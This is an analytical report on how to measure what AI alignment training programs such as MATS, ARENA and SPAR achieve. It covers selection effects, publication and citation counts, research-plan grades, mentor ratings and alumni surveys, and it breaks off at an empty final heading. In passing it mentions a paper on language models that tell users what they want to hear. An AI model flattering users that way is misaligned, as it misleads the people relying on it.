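# Evaluating the research output of alignment mentorship and training programs

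## What the programs do and what it means to measure their effect

Alignment training programs prepare people for research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. The programs last from about one month to about five. Some pay participants to carry out a project under an established researcher, while others teach the programming and machine-learning skills that such projects require. Three of the best known are MATS, ARENA and SPAR. Alumni work at AI companies, nonprofit research groups and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

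The programs report their success mostly in papers, jobs and survey answers. These are outcomes, which an observer can see after a program ends, whatever caused them. Funders and mentors need to know how much of these outcomes the program caused, which is harder to determine. The sums at stake have grown, and in 2026 Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, raised $50 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving for two years of work. Much of the evidence on what such money buys comes from the programs themselves, which also use that evidence to recruit applicants.

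### A fellowship, a bootcamp and part-time projects

MATS (originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is a full-time research fellowship. Its next cohort runs for 12 weeks, from January 19 to April 10, 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS pays each fellow $6,400 a month, covers housing, meals and travel, and provides a computing budget of up to $8,000 a month, or $16,000 for technical work. The stipend is 28% higher than the $5,000 a month offered for autumn 2026, the first autumn cohort and part of a move to three cohorts a year. MATS says its purpose is to solve the "talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research, and it reports 631 alumni so far. According to the Longterm Wiki, which summarizes other organizations' pages, the summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors and was MATS's largest up to then.

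After a general application and some tests, candidates apply to streams, each made up of a mentor or team of mentors and the fellows they choose. Each stream has an agenda, a line of research with its own questions and methods, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network). According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the program page for the cohort that began on September 28, fellows work 40 hours a week, including at least one hour with their mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project and helps when it stalls. Fellows usually submit a research plan halfway through and present their results at a closing symposium. Many then stay on, because MATS funds extensions of 6 to 12 months for more than 80% of those who apply. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether to measure the effect of the 12-week program alone or to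 include the extension, which brings the total closer to a year.

The mentorship fellows get also varies a good deal from stream to stream. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, fellows meet with their mentor for at least an hour a week, and two or three hours is not unusual. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects, let fellows try them out for about a week, then match them to projects by preference. One biosecurity mentor offers two half-hour meetings a week on strategy, leaves the choice of project largely to the fellow, and warns applicants not to expect help with debugging. Any single figure for MATS is an average over these different arrangements.

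ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering. It has a curriculum and teaching assistants, and its participants do not join a mentor's agenda. The ninth round runs from October 5 to November 6, 2026, with about 30 people, at the London Initiative for Safe AI, an office that several alignment organizations share. An optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. Participants then spend a week each on:

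- transformers (the architecture behind current language models) and interpretability;
- reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does well;
- the evaluation of models, including how to build a benchmark.

ARENA participants spend most of the course pair programming through set exercises and finish with a one-week project. ARENA pays no stipend but covers travel, housing and food. It scheduled two other rounds for 2026: ARENA 7.0 in January, also for about 30 people, and ARENA 8.0 in May and June. If ARENA 8.0 was the same size, the three rounds had about 90 places in total.

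ARENA's stated mission is to provide "the ML engineering skills, community, and confidence" for technical safety work. The course includes only one week of research, at the end, so a count of papers would miss most of what it is for. Participants' skills and next steps are fairer outcomes to measure. The first of ARENA's four stated goals is to "find high-quality participants", which concerns choosing people, and the teaching comes after it. Employers may well value a course that finds good people and vouches for them, but a list of alumni jobs doesn't separate the effect of that vouching from the effect of the teaching.

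SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a remote, part-time program whose stated aim is to let aspiring researchers work with professionals on projects that address risks from AI. According to *Research program for AI risks*, the front page of SPAR's website, fellows, whom SPAR calls mentees, work 5 to 20 hours a week for three months and then present to research organizations at an online conference. SPAR also claims there that most projects lead to papers or preprints with mentees among the co-authors. A fellow works roughly 65 to 260 hours in total, compared with 480 in the 12 weeks of MATS.

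SPAR's *Apps now open for Spring 2026* asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours of supervision a week. In return, they can apply for up to $30,000 for research expenses and choose their own fellows, or none if no applicant suits them. SPAR typically looks for mentors with the research experience of a late PhD student or a MATS fellow, so many of them are fairly junior.

SPAR has also changed in size more than the other programs. Students at Berkeley organized the first round there in spring 2023, with 12 researchers and 38 participants. SPAR listed more than 80 projects by autumn 2025 and more than 130 by spring 2026. For the latest round, Kairos reports 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expects to accept well over 500 fellows.

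AI laboratories also have their own fellowships. More than 200 people have joined Anthropic's four-month fellowship since early 2025, and OpenAI's pilot runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026).

People move between these programs. ARENA names MATS among the places its alumni go next, and MATS fellows can become SPAR mentors. One person may therefore attend two or three programs and appear in the alumni figures of each. Adding those figures together can overstate the number of new researchers even if each figure is accurate, and no program can claim that person's whole career as its own effect.

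### What a list of alumni jobs leaves open

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people, jobs or research without the program. The program effect is the difference between participants' outcomes and their counterfactual outcomes. When SPAR started, its student organizers wrote that a primary goal of university alignment groups is to "produce counterfactual alignment researchers", meaning people who would not have entered the field without those groups.

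Without a given program, its participants would rarely have been idle. Someone whom MATS turns away may join SPAR, get a place at a lab, work through ARENA's public course material alone, or apply again. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times. A program's effect is therefore the gain over the participant's next-best route. As good routes multiply, the effect of any one program tends to shrink, even if its teaching stays just as good.

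A recent count by Kairos shows how hard it is to tell what a program caused. Kairos went through its historical program data, had an AI agent search for people's current jobs, and checked the matches by hand. It identified around 80 people who had moved into full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after one of its programs. Kairos calls the estimate conservative, and it probably is as a count of outcomes, but it doesn't show how many of these people would have found such jobs anyway. Kairos acknowledges that this is harder to be sure of. It still attributes a large fraction of the 80 mainly to its own efforts because it reaches people early, many of them had dealt with no other program, and its surveys before and after each program support the view. Early contact is a fair reason to expect a larger effect, since a student who has barely heard of the field has fewer other ways in.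 The lack of other contacts is weaker evidence, since someone who met only Kairos might have met another group a year later.

When an alumnus of a program gets a research job, the field has not necessarily gained a researcher. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone about as good, the alumnus has replaced that person, and the field has gained little. How often this happens depends on whether jobs or qualified people are scarcer. If organizations have money for posts they cannot fill, each newly trained person adds nearly one researcher to the field. Training mostly changes who gets the job when several strong candidates compete for each post. MATS assumes a shortage of people when it describes a talent bottleneck. Kairos argued in April 2026 that the field's biggest gap was no longer researchers but generalists, the people who start and run projects. If that is right, one more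 researcher adds less than before, and one more founder may add a good deal.

Mentor load is the time a mentor spends on supervision that could have gone to research. Net agenda output is what an agenda produces with the added juniors, minus what the mentor would have produced in that time. SPAR says that mentors "expand their capacity" by taking part, which amounts to a claim that the juniors add more than the mentor gives up. That may be true, but a SPAR mentor who spends ten hours a week for three months gives up about 130 hours, more than three full working weeks. At MATS the contractual minimum is 12 hours of meetings against a fellow's 480 hours of work, but this leaves out messages, comments on drafts and the time a mentor spends choosing fellows and preparing projects. An hour of a senior researcher's time may also be worth several of a newcomer's, so comparing hours is not enough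 to show whether the agenda gains.

### Separating the program from its choice of people

The simplest way to look for a program effect is to compare the people a program admitted with the people it rejected. The trouble is that the program did not draw names from a hat. It picked applicants who seemed likely to do well, and some of them would have done well without it. The part of the difference that exists for this reason is the selection effect. In words:

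observed difference = program effect + selection effect

In symbols, let *A* be the share of admitted people who later work in the field and *R* the share of rejected applicants who do. Let *C* be the share of the admitted people who would have worked in the field had the program turned them away. Then:

*A* − *R* = (*A* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The first bracket is the program effect, because it compares the same people with and without the program. The second is the selection effect, because it compares two groups of people when neither attends. The equation needs no assumptions, because *C* is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. It also holds for averages, such as papers per person. An evaluator has to apply it to each outcome separately, since a program could have a large effect on people's papers and a small effect on their jobs.

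In a hypothetical program, 80% of admitted applicants later work in the field, but 60% of all admitted applicants would have done so even if rejected. Among rejected applicants, 30% work in the field. The raw gap is 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points, of which 80 − 60 = 20 points are the program's effect and 60 − 30 = 30 points are due to selection. Attributing the whole gap to the program would overstate its effect by a factor of 2.5.

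An evaluator with good records can find *A* and *R* by tracing what became of everyone who applied. Nobody can observe *C*, because the admitted people were not turned away. The same 50-point gap fits very different programs, depending on what *C* is (all figures again invented):

| Admitted people who would have entered the field anyway (*C*) | Program effect | Selection effect |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50 points | 0 points |
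| 60% | 20 points | 30 points |
| 75% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 85% | −5 points | 55 points |

The case in the last row is possible because a fellowship could draw someone away from a doctorate or a job offer that would have been more likely to lead into the field.

Programs often publish *A* alone. MATS, for example, reports that 75% of the alumni who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. Using that figure alone to measure success assumes that none of those people would have entered the field without MATS. The figure is useful for knowing where alumni work, but it is compatible with either a large or a small program effect.

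Programs also face an incentive problem. Admitting people who are already well on their way is the best way to get a high *A*, but those people also have a high *C*. To have a large effect, a program should look for applicants with the widest gap between *A* and *C*, which may mean passing over some of the strongest. MATS says that it looks for talent "that traditional pipelines might overlook". To the extent that it finds such people, its selection effect should be smaller than one would expect from its competitive admissions.

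A reliable estimate of 20 points also wouldn't carry over to a program twice the size, because it is an average over the people the program admitted and provides little information about the applicants it would reach by adding places. This matters for SPAR because it has grown. Kairos says that many of the new applications seem to be of lower quality, though the number of strong ones has also risen. The extra fellows might gain less than earlier ones because they are less prepared, or more because they have fewer alternatives.

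The equation covers only participants. Suppose the hypothetical program with the 20-point effect admitted 100 people. It would then have added 20 people who would not otherwise be in the field. If employers would have filled half of those 20 jobs with someone about as good, the field gained ten researchers, while the alumni page shows 80. An evaluator would also have to subtract the research that mentors gave up during the program.

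## Measuring research output: papers, citations, graded plans and mentor ratings

Evaluators have to measure research output before they can estimate how much of it is due to a program and how much to the people it selected. MATS tracks its fellows' publications and citations, has reviewers grade a research plan that each fellow writes during the program, and has mentors rate the fellows they supervise. Publications and citations take years to accumulate, while grades and ratings are available by the end of the program. If an early measure predicted the later ones, MATS could judge a cohort sooner, but so far the plan grades have predicted almost nothing.

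### An unsigned analysis of MATS's records

The fullest figures come from MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses on a website dated May 10, 2026. The analyses combine MATS's application data, mentor evaluations, plan reviews and publication tracker, with names removed, to help design selection for the autumn 2026 cohort. They are unsigned, the site is outside MATS's domain, and a search found no MATS page that links to it. The author had access to internal data and makes recommendations in the first person, so they are probably a staff member or contractor writing for colleagues. An AI coding tool may have written part of the site, since one technical note ends with "Saved to project memory".

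The site is best treated as a working document. Its text sometimes contradicts the tables next to it, and the tables sometimes differ from one another by one person (one lists 12 published fellows in the newest cohort, another lists 13). Where the text and tables disagree, the tables are safer to rely on. The site's advantage over MATS's recruiting material is that its author wanted to find out what works and reports several results that don't flatter the program.

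### Publication rates and the extension

MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one of the 31 analyses, covers 382 fellows from cohort 5.0 (winter 2023–24) to cohort 9.0 (winter 2026). A fellow counts as published if MATS's tracker lists at least one publication for them. The percentages below are from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, which uses the same records.

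| Latest cohort | Fellows | With at least one publication | Median publications | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 26 | 54% | 1 | 41.7 |
| 5.1 | 25 | 76% | 1 | 45.9 |
| 6.0 | 42 | 62% | 1 | 33.0 |
| 6.1 | 33 | 94% | 3 | 37.8 |
| 7.0 | 27 | 70% | 2 | 10.3 |
| 7.1 | 46 | 80% | 2 | 18.9 |
| 8.0 | 21 | 48% | 0 | 0.9 |
| 8.1 | 75 | 63% | 1 | 8.3 |
| 9.0 | 87 | 14% | 0 | 2.2 |

The labels ending in .1 refer to fellows who stayed for the extension. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, which MATS published in February 2025, uses "MATS 5.1" for the four-month extension after the winter 2023–24 program. The 75 people in the 8.1 row also match the count in *Apply to MATS 9.0*, a recruiting post, which says that 75 of the 98 researchers in the previous program were continuing into the extension.

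The table lists each fellow once, under their latest cohort, so the rows from 5.0 to 8.0 contain people who left after the main program. The tracker has 584 entries for 382 fellows, probably because someone who did both phases has two entries.

In every cohort, the fellows who stayed were more likely to have published than those who left. The gap was 22 percentage points in cohort 5, 32 in cohort 6, 10 in cohort 7 and 15 in cohort 8. These gaps can't be read as the effect of the extension, because MATS chose who could stay. For the spring 2024 extension it accepted 36 of 50 applicants, and the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* lists the mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan as the criteria. A fellow with a supportive mentor and a grant was already more likely to finish a paper. Fellows also chose whether to apply, and someone whose project had failed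 had less reason to ask for four more months on it.

The extension very likely has some effect. Almost all the fellows in the spring 2024 extension wanted to continue because they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main program and were far from publishable results. The extension gave them four more months of full-time work and a May deadline for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. More time on a half-finished project should produce more papers. But the gap in the table reflects both this extra time and the selection effect, and the records don't allow anyone to separate the two. Some of the people who left may also have taken jobs in which they publish less, which would widen the gap even if the extension had no effect.

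The comparison has become less informative as more fellows stay. Only 21 of the 96 cohort 8 fellows in the table left after the main program, and such a small group may be unusual in many ways. Cohort 9 has no extension row yet, so its 14% covers everyone, including people whom MATS will later count under 9.1. It isn't comparable with the 48% for cohort 8.0, which covers only the fellows who left after the main program. Combining each cohort's two rows avoids this problem and gives publication rates of 65% for cohort 5, 76% for cohort 6, 77% for cohort 7 and 59% for cohort 8.

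### How much of the decline is time

The drop from 59% to 14% between the last two cohorts is less alarming given how long each has had to publish. MATS estimates that fellows from 6.0 have had about two years and those from 9.0 about six months.

A simple adjustment is to suppose that fellows without a publication have the same chance of getting their first one in every half-year. If 14% publish in the first six months, 86% have not. After four such periods the share still unpublished would be 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86, or about 55%, so the share with a publication after two years would be:

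1 − (1 − 0.14)⁴ ≈ 0.45

That is much better than 14%, but below the 62% for cohort 6.0 and far below the 76% for cohort 6 as a whole. Either the newest fellows are publishing less, or the chance of publishing changes over time. Research takes time to do and write up, and many fellows then wait for a conference deadline, so fellows probably publish few papers in the first months and many more later.

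Cohort 8 supports this explanation. It ran in summer 2025, and 59% of its fellows had published by May 2026, somewhat less than a year later. The constant-rate calculation predicts only 26% after a full year. When MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, 33% of the 18 respondents from 8.1 reported a publication, compared with 63% of the 75 people in the later tracker. The samples differ, so the rise isn't an exact measure of progress. But MATS warns that its more engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond to the survey, so the true early rate was probably below 33%.

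The adjustment also depends heavily on how much time fellows are assumed to have had. Cohort 9.0 ran in winter 2026, so six months seems too long for an analysis dated May 10. If its fellows had had about four months, the same method would give about 60% after two years instead of 45%. A forecast this sensitive to the assumed time is not much use for ranking cohorts.

The better method is to compare every cohort at the same age, for example by counting publications within 12 and 24 months of the end of the main program. MATS would need a date for each publication and would have to wait for the newer cohorts to reach those ages. For now, only the older cohorts' rates have had time to settle, and they show no clear trend. Cohort 5 has had the most time to publish and has a lower rate than cohorts 6 and 7, but with only 51 to 75 fellows in each, a difference of 11 or 12 points could easily be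 chance.

Waiting longer makes it harder to attribute papers to the program. A paper that appears within a year of the program is usually the fellow's MATS project, while one that appears two years later may come from the fellow's next job. A paper from that job is still a fair career outcome to report, but the employer paid for the research and someone else supervised it.

### What counts as a publication, and who gets the credit

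A publication rate also depends on what counts as a publication. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 people responded, 46% of the target group. Of these, 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS. The most common type, at 45%, was a post on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field discusses its work. A forum post can contain real research, but it hasn't been peer reviewed, so a rate that includes posts isn't comparable with a rate for conference papers.

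The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that about 75% of fellows published their results in some form, such as a paper, blog post or codebase. It also gives a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed work, but defines it inconsistently. The summary gives it as a share of the fellows who published something, which would be about 43% of the whole cohort, while a later passage gives it as a share of the whole cohort. The follow-up survey and interviews reached only 18 of the 36 fellows, so whichever figure is correct may rest on a small sample.

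Credit for a paper is harder to assign. The front page of MATS's website, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, features two papers. The first, from 2023, is about language models that tell users what they want to hear, and MATS lists one of its 19 authors as a fellow. The second, from August 2026, is about extracting hidden reasoning from commercial models, and two of its eight authors are fellows.

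If an evaluator gives a program full credit for any paper with a fellow on it, these count as two papers. Splitting the credit equally among authors gives the fellows one nineteenth of the first paper and a quarter of the second, about 0.3 of a paper in total. Equal shares are usually wrong too, since one or two people tend to do most of the work on a machine-learning paper, and a fellow might be one of them. A useful third figure would be the number of papers with a fellow as first author, which would include the second paper but not the first, on which the fellow is second author.

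Even a first-author paper may be weak evidence of what the fellow can do alone. One reader of MATS's report on its summer 2023 program pointed out that a fellow could have excellent output because the mentor handed over a ready-made project. That fellow would not have had to learn how to come up with ideas or choose between research directions. Most MATS alumni will need to do both if they go on to lead projects, so this is a weakness in the measure. The paper might also have been written without MATS, and MATS has asked alumni about this in surveys.

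Paper counts can also miss successful mentoring. In the discussion of the same report, MATS's staff said that some mentors play down research output and encourage fellows to change direction often, to improve their judgment about which questions are worth pursuing. A fellow could learn a great deal this way without producing any visible output. Another mentor later described choosing people who would be happy to think for the whole program without feeling pressure to produce something others could see.

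Most fellows feel pressure to publish, with good reason. At the end of the summer 2023 MATS program, the obstacle to an alignment career that fellows named most often was their publication record. If funders also judged MATS by its paper count, fellows and staff would have an incentive to prefer projects with quick experiments to slower theoretical work. Research agendas differ a lot in how fast they produce papers, so the paper count partly reflects which agendas MATS supports.

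### Citations

Citations are meant to capture whether anyone used the research. MATS reports more than 220 papers with over 19,000 citations, or about 86 per paper, and an h-index of 59, meaning 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. About a year earlier, *Apply to MATS 9.0* listed more than 115 papers, 5,200 citations and an h-index of 32. Since then, the number of papers has nearly doubled, and the number of citations has grown to more than 3.5 times the earlier figure.

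The total citations and h-index of papers coauthored by MATS fellows are good evidence that other researchers are paying attention to this work, but poor evidence about whether MATS is getting better. Old papers keep collecting citations, so the total would have grown even if recent fellows had written nothing. For the same reason, an h-index almost never falls. A larger program will also usually have a higher h-index than a smaller program of equal quality.

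Average citations per fellow favor older cohorts even more than publication rates do, because a paper has to appear before anyone can cite it. The averages are above 40 in both halves of cohort 5 and below 10 in cohorts 8 and 9. A few highly cited papers can also raise an average substantially. Cohort 9.0 has a mean of 2.2 citations, against 0.9 for 8.0, although 9.0 is newer and far fewer of its fellows have published. If the 2.2 is an average over all 87 fellows, the 12 who have published share about 190 citations, and one popular paper could account for most of them. Counting per person also credits each fellow on a shared paper with all of its citations.

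The number of citations also depends on the size of the field. Many more researchers might cite a paper on interpretability than an equally good paper on the mathematics of agency. Well-known co-authors attract readers too, so a fellow who joins a large team at a leading AI company has an advantage unrelated to the fellow's own work. The share of fellows whose best paper passes a citation threshold within two years, broken down by agenda, would be more informative than a mean. It would still measure attention, which is only loosely related to whether the research makes AI systems safer.

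### Grades for research plans

A research plan is available much sooner than a paper. In the summer 2023 version, fellows had to describe the AI risk that motivated their work, explain how their research might reduce it, and set out a concrete project. One staff member and seven alumni graded the plans. The grades measure how well fellows can argue for a project in writing, which is useful for winning grants but may have little to do with running experiments.

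MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these grades with mentor ratings and publications. SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for the plans of different cohorts. The rubric changed between cohorts, and the average score fell from 79.8 in cohort 8.0 to 2.8 in cohort 9.0 only because the scale was different. MATS therefore used rank correlations, which show whether fellows with higher grades in a cohort also tend to rank higher on another measure. A value of 1 means both measures rank fellows in the same order, 0 means there is no tendency either way, and −1 means the orders are opposite.

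| Cohort | Correlation with mentor rating | Correlation with having any publication | Correlation with number of publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 (76 fellows) | 0.03 |
| 8.0 | 0.11 (98 fellows) | −0.03 (100 fellows) | −0.04 |
| 9.0 | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 (87 fellows) | 0.04 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.23, is weak. It means that the ranking by grade accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ranking by mentor rating. Two of the six correlations with publications are negative and all six are within 0.08 of zero, although the site calls them "generally positive". The result for cohort 9.0 means very little because so few of its fellows have published yet.

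MATS also describes the link with mentor ratings as decreasing from cohort to cohort, but the samples are so small that the apparent decline could be chance. The approximate 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily, running from about zero to 0.44 for the correlation of 0.23 and from about −0.15 to 0.27 for the correlation of 0.06.

The plan grades may predict so little for several reasons. MATS suggests that reviewers may reward a convincing account of how the work reduces risk, while mentors care more about how well the fellow carries it out. MATS also found in summer 2023 that fellows put little effort into the plan if they already had funding or didn't intend to apply for the extension, and some mentors told them to spend the time on research instead. A fellow busy with a good project could therefore get a low grade.

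Measurement error would weaken the correlation further. If the true correlation between the quality of a plan and the quality of a fellow's work were 0.4, and half of the variation in each set of scores were noise, the observed correlation would be only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Nobody has published the figures needed to make this correction for MATS, such as how closely two reviewers agree on the same plan. Having two people grade each plan independently would measure that agreement with little extra effort.

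The lack of a link between plan grades and publications is harder to explain. Plan quality was one of the criteria for the extension, at least in spring 2024, and fellows who take the extension publish more. If MATS still gives the plan much weight, this alone should create some positive correlation, even if good plans don't improve the research. MATS concludes that the plan is worth keeping because it makes fellows think their project through, and that mentor ratings are the cleaner measure of how well someone did. The first conclusion seems reasonable, but the second needs separate evidence, because a weak correlation between two measures doesn't show which one is less accurate.

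### Mentor ratings

Mentors see far more of a fellow's work than reviewers do, including whether the fellow debugs carefully, changes their mind when an experiment fails, or needs constant direction, which a paper may not show. In recent cohorts, MATS has recorded mentors' ratings of fellows on four dimensions: domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment (how much the fellow shares the goal of reducing risks from AI). The fellow's overall rating, out of 10, is the average of the four.

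The four scores largely rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between people. This combination captures 62% of the variation in cohort 6.0, 60% in 7.0, 66% in 8.0 and 69% in 9.0, compared with about 25% if the scores were unrelated. It gives the four scores nearly equal weight, so it is close to a plain average. These percentages correspond to a typical correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between any two scores.

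MATS calls this a halo effect, the tendency to let an overall impression of someone influence every specific judgment about them. A mentor who is impressed by a fellow's experiments may give a high score for mission alignment without thinking much about it. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the ratings were accurate and strong fellows tended to be strong at everything. People who care more about AI risk may well have read more about it, for example. To distinguish between these explanations, MATS could have two people rate each fellow independently and check whether one person's skill score still predicts the other's alignment score. If the correlation mostly disappeared, the halo effect would be the better explanation.

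The ratings are also slightly less one-dimensional than MATS suggests. A second combination of the four scores accounts for another 21% to 23% of the variation in every cohort, though the text on the site gives its share as about 10% to 15%. This combination might, for example, separate technical ability from motivation, but MATS advises against reading much into it because each cohort has only about 100 fellows. In practice, a mentor's four scores provide one fairly clear signal and perhaps part of a second.

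Cohort averages have barely moved:

| Cohort | Fellows | Mean rating | Median rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 7.25 | 22% |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 7.38 | 33% |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 7.25 | 25% |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 7.50 | 40% |

MATS sees no clear jump in quality and puts the share of fellows rated at least 8 at around 25% to 35%. The table shows a wider range, from 22% to 40%. The rise from 25% in cohort 8.0 to 40% in 9.0 is larger than chance alone would usually produce in groups of this size, so the fellows, the mentors or the form the mentors filled in may have changed. MATS notes that it used different instruments in different cohorts.

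A more basic difficulty in interpreting stable averages is that mentors probably judge fellows against what they have come to expect from MATS. The mean would stay near 7.3 if each cohort were stronger than the last and mentors raised their standards to match, but also if neither the fellows' quality nor the mentors' standards changed. The ratings are more useful for comparing fellows of the same mentor than for comparing cohorts.

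Mentor ratings are less reliable for comparing fellows who had different mentors. In the winter 2023–24 program, mentors at the large AI companies gave their fellows an average of 7.3 for alignment with the aim of reducing AI risk, while other mentors gave theirs 8.0. MATS thought that the company mentors were probably stricter and also had fellows who cared less about that aim. It could not tell how much each explanation contributed because no fellow had ratings from both groups.

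Readers of the summer 2023 report raised the related problem of grade inflation. MATS had announced that, for 94% of fellows, mentors gave a score of 7 or higher when asked how much they wanted the fellow's research to continue. One commenter replied that people generally treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the result sounded more like 6% of fellows failing than 94% succeeding. MATS answered that the form had defined 5 as on the fence and 10 as very disappointed if the research stopped. It added that 18% of projects had received a 10 and another 28% a 9. The commenter still thought that people inflate scores on such scales, but agreed that 46% at 9 or 10 looked like a good result.

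A MATS mentor then described doing almost the opposite, giving 7s and 8s to people who seemed exciting and feeling bad about giving a 9 or 10 unless it was obviously justified. So an 8 can be high praise from one mentor and a polite, lukewarm score from another. Publishing the whole distribution, as MATS did in its reply, helps more than a headline about everyone rated above 7. Adjusting each score for that mentor's average would also help, but many mentors have only one or two fellows, too few to establish an average.

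Mentors also have reasons to rate fellows generously. They usually chose the fellows, and they may be coauthors on the fellows' papers. In spring 2024, their endorsement also helped decide who could stay for the extension. Outside reviewers would have none of these incentives. If they scored samples of each fellow's work from the first and last weeks, without knowing which was which, their scores would also measure improvement, which a single mentor rating cannot do.

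## Alumni surveys: jobs and what participants say would have happened otherwise

Mentor ratings and plan grades cover only the program itself, but MATS exists to change what people do afterwards. To find out whether it does, MATS asks alumni where they work and what they think would have happened without the program. The job figures can mislead because many alumni never reply. The answers to the second question could mislead even if everyone replied, because alumni have to guess what they would have done without MATS.

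### The 2024 survey and the alumni who did not reply

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of about 157 (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work, including 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control (using AI systems safely even if they turn out to be misaligned) and 29% who were doing alignment research independently.

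About 85 alumni didn't reply, and what they were doing makes a large difference. The 78% corresponds to 56 people. The share of all alumni in alignment work was therefore:

- 56 ÷ 157 ≈ 36% if none of the silent alumni were in the field;
- (56 + 85) ÷ 157 ≈ 90% if all of them were.

These bounds are far apart because they allow for every possible answer from the alumni who didn't reply. The true share was probably below 78%, since people who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. If alumni who didn't reply were half as likely as respondents to be in alignment work, the overall share would be 57%. For jobs and internships alone, leaving out independent research, the bounds are 22% and 76%.

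The categories are also loose. "Conducting alignment research independently" could describe someone with a year's grant or someone between jobs. The descriptions of current work that MATS quotes include a project at AI Safety Camp, another training program, and a postdoc on other topics, held by someone who thinks about alignment in their spare time. One respondent had been applying for suitable AI safety positions for years, found short-term grants too stressful, and had begun to doubt that they would add much.

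MATS first reported that 7% of respondents were working on AI capabilities (research that makes AI systems more powerful), but later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Of the five people originally counted, two had not finished the program in the period the survey covered, and two others had replied too late to be in the dataset. With 72 respondents, miscounting a few people can change a small percentage fivefold. MATS generally counted safety staff at AI companies under alignment, so the 1.4% is not the share of alumni who work at those companies.

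The survey is even less informative about how hard it was to find work. MATS reports that 54% of respondents applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews, and that 64% of those who gave details accepted an offer. People who applied and failed in the first round are missing from both figures, so neither is a success rate for applicants.

The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports a smaller but more detailed follow-up, which reached 18 of the extension's 36 fellows. Of those 18, 61% (about 11 people) were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, the share for the whole group could be anywhere from 31% to 81%. Only one of the fellows reached worked at a technical safety organization, while six were doing independent research, four were pursuing a PhD and three had not found employment by December 2024. Most had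 hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded.

### The 2025 survey and the newest placement claims

The survey from the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 replies. It was opt-in, and MATS gives no response rate in its unsigned analysis of the records. A few months later, MATS reported 446 fellows to date in a recruiting post for summer 2026. If the survey went to nearly all of them, about 28% replied. At that rate, even if every respondent worked in AI safety, the survey alone would show only that at least 28% of alumni did.

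The survey's employment figures are unusable. The analysis has a table of outcomes for the 106 respondents from cohort 4.0 onward. Its percentages convert to about 101 people at AI safety organizations and 86 at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced AI models, so at least 81 people would have to be in both groups. That much overlap isn't credible, even though a company's safety team could count as both. All 18 respondents from the latest extension appear under frontier labs, when they had probably only just started it. The text below the table gives a range of 50% to 80% or more for AI safety organizations, but the lowest figure in the table is 83%. An error in processing the answers seems likely.

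The table's funding figures are plausible. About 46% of the 106 alumni had received funding after MATS, and the share was 90% in cohort 4.0 but 30% or less in cohorts 7 and 8. Alumni of earlier cohorts have had longer to win grants, and recent alumni may have needed them less if they stayed on MATS's extension funding. The decline therefore doesn't show that funders have become less interested in MATS alumni.

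MATS's most recent placement claims are in its recruiting material:

| Program advertised | Researchers or alumni to date | Alumni the claim covers | Working in AI safety or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2026 | More than 450 | Graduated before 2025 | 80% |
| Autumn 2026 | More than 500 | Graduated before 2025 | 80% |
| Winter 2027 | 631 | Graduated before 2026 | 75% |

The summer figures come from a mailing-list advert by Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS. The other two rows come from MATS's autumn and winter adverts. In its own post for the summer program, MATS dropped the restriction to people who had graduated before 2025 and claimed that about 80% of alumni worked in the field. This claim is broader because it includes people who had only just finished.

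The fall from 80% to 75% partly reflects the addition of a year of newer graduates. Cohorts 7 and 8 finished their main programs in 2025 and had about 180 fellows in total. If they made up 180 of the 446 alumni and the earlier graduates were still at 80%, then about 68% of the 2025 graduates were in the field, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures. Some newer graduates may have gone back to finish a degree or still been looking for a job, so their lower rate isn't good evidence that MATS has become less effective.

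MATS does not explain in any of the three adverts how it calculated its percentage. In the discussion of the 2024 survey, MATS said it was separately looking up where each alumnus worked, because the survey data was incomplete and employers are usually public. The 75% may come from such a search, in which case survey non-response would matter much less. MATS would still need to publish how many people it could not find and what it counts as working in AI safety. Its leadership said in 2026 that an updated impact analysis was in preparation, but it does not appear to be public yet.

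### What alumni say MATS changed

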